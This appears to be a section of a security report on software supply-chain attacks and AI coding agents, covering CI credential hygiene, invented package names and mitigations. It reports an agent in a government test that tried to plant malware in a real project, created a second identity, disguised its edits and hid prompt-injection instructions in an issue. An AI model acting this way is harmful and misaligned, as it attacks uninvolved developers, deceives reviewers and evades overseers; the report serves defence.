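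Attackers can switch to code that runs after installation. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes an attack of 17 November 2026 on Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, in which the malware ran whenever Python started rather than at installation. The two releases were up for about 45 minutes, long enough for about 200 downloads at the package's usual rate of 190,000 a month. Any cooldown of an hour or more before installing new releases would have blocked both.

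Projects should keep credentials away from outside code where possible. They can install dependencies and run tests in one job without credentials, then publish from another job that runs as little outside code as possible. LiteLLM made this change after March. PyPI also recommends requiring a person to approve each release and avoiding workflows that outsiders can start with their own text, such as the title of a proposed change. The Nx attack began in such a workflow.

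Even when separate jobs build and publish a package, a malicious dependency can alter the package in the build job, and the publishing job will release it with a genuine attestation. The second malicious release of Microsoft's toolkit also targeted the identity token that a GitHub workflow can request, which Trusted Publishing relies on. A job that doesn't publish should not have permission to request that token.

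The last barrier is an egress limit, a firewall outside the build machine that allows connections only to a short list of addresses, such as the registry and the code host. This would have stopped LiteLLM's malware from sending stolen credentials to the attacker's server, as it tried to do. But it would not have stopped the Nx malware, which posted what it stole on GitHub under the victim's account, or the tj-actions malware, which printed credentials in a public build log. Few builds can block GitHub, so the list has to be combined with tokens that can't create repositories. Private logs also help. GitHub's plans from March include network limits for its build machines.

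### Package names that models invent

Spracklen and colleagues made the main measurement of how often language models recommend packages that don't exist. In 2024, they had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open-source models invented 21.7%. The models invented 205,474 names in all.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names they produced against the live registries in November.

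| Models | Invented share of package mentions |
|---|---|
| Open-source models, 2024 average | 21.7% |
| Commercial models, 2024 average | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |

The large gap between open and commercial models has disappeared, at least for the one open model Churilov tested. The best commercial models have hardly improved, since GPT-4 Turbo already had an error rate of only 3.6% in 2024. These rates are hard to measure. Earlier versions of Churilov's study gave rates about a quarter higher, partly because Python modules often have different names from the packages that contain them, and correct code that loaded such modules was counted as wrong.

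These figures describe models that answer from memory. Churilov did not test agents that could correct themselves after searching the registry or seeing an install fail. He also ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning to save money. Stronger models have appeared since April, so 4% is probably too high for a good agent today, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

An attacker can register any unused package name that a model invents, unless the registry protects it. Churilov sent PyPI the names that all five models had invented, and PyPI found that 41 of them could still be registered despite its list of forbidden names and its rules on similar spellings. On npm, four names were protected because they belonged to an organisation's namespace.

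Attackers have made little use of this so far. Of the 2,282 names that the models invented, someone registered 25 within about six months. One of those contained malware, and 22 were packages whose contents Churilov did not inspect. If models produced all the invented names equally often, with about 4.5% of mentions invented, the chance that a mention led to the one known malicious package would be

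0.045 × 1/2,282 ≈ 0.00002, or about one in 50,000.

If all 25 were malicious, the rate would be about one in 2,000. A competent attacker would choose the names that models invent most often, so the risk could grow quickly. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, and an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several AI companies. At least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

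Checking that a package exists is a poor defence, because an attacker may have already registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a coding agent that extracts package names from the model's answer, matches module names to the packages that contain them, and then judges each package by its registry metadata. If a name looks invented, the agent prompts the model again with a setting that makes its answers more varied, and eventually passes the task to another model.

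The project's age is the most useful metadata. A cooldown blocks a newly claimed name because none of its versions is old enough, but only for three days. An agent could apply a stricter test to names that come from the model's memory, and ask a person if the package first appeared after the model's training data ends. The model cannot have learned about such a package, so it has probably invented the name and somebody else has since registered it. This test doesn't work for names the agent has just read in a document, as Mythos 5 had with mlflow-ui. For those, the agent would also need to check the package's origin, for instance whether the MLflow project's own pages link to it.

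### An agent's attempt on a real project

Harmful code can also enter a package before the package reaches a registry, when somebody gets the code accepted into the project's source. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried this in July. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running 122 hacking exercises on simulated networks. The agents had internet access, and the institute had switched off the filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations.

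Nine of the ten runs were by Claude Mythos 5 (21% of its runs) and one was by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of its runs). The institute doesn't present this as a comparison of the two models, and most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

That agent had wrongly concluded that a real developer's software was connected to the exercise. It spent 34 hours trying to get malware into the project, hidden in a proposed change that also fixed a real bug, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It created a second identity to vouch for the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier work to make it look harmless.

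People stopped the attack. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* names the person who challenged the change as Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas with no role in the project. The two accounts' replies made him doubt his judgement, so he ran the code in a sandbox, examined it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then rejected the change.

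Automated checks contributed less. The institute's network monitoring raised an alarm on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the agents' misbehaviour began. Outgoing traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, triggered the alarm. The monitoring did not check for malicious code. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. GitHub suspended an account that the agent had used for other malicious repositories, but the agent could open more accounts. The project's automated tests would probably have passed the change, because the agent had written the malware to stay inactive on build servers.

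Few of the other controls in this section would have helped. If the maintainer had accepted the change, the project's normal release process would have built the malware into its installers, and neither the workflow nor the credentials would have looked unusual. The institute concedes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being alert. It is adding live monitoring and stricter network limits to these exercises. Maintainers can't count on help from a passing student either. The practical lesson for projects is to run an unknown contributor's code in a sealed sandbox before merging it, preferably one that doesn't look like a build server.

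### Agents that hold repository credentials

The same agent also tried to get in by opening an issue (a public bug report) on a second project by the same developer and hiding instructions in it for the developer's coding agent. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text that it is supposed to treat only as information. The institute says the serious attempts failed.

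Of the documented targets, the developer's agent is the most similar to an agent that works inside CI. Projects use CI agents to sort bug reports, review changes or write fixes. Such an agent reads text from anyone who can open an issue, and it may hold a token that can change the repository. The Nx attack also combined outside text with a token of this kind, but the text was the title of a proposed change, and it went into a shell command instead of a model. Cleaning up the input solved the problem for shell commands because a program can mark where the data begins and ends, but nobody has an equally reliable way to do that for a language model.

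Projects therefore have to limit what a misled agent can do. An agent that sorts issues needs to read the repository and write comments, but it does not need publishing credentials or access to other repositories. An agent that writes code can propose a change and leave the merge to a person. It should not be able to edit workflows or approve its own proposals, and a stranger's comment should not be enough to start it. If it has to install packages to test its work, it can do so in a separate job without the token.

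LiteLLM's platform for coding agents lacked nearly all of these controls. It used an unrestricted token that belonged to an owner of the organisation. If the token had only allowed changes to be proposed in one repository, the attacker who took it in October could have done little more than propose a change and hope that somebody merged it.
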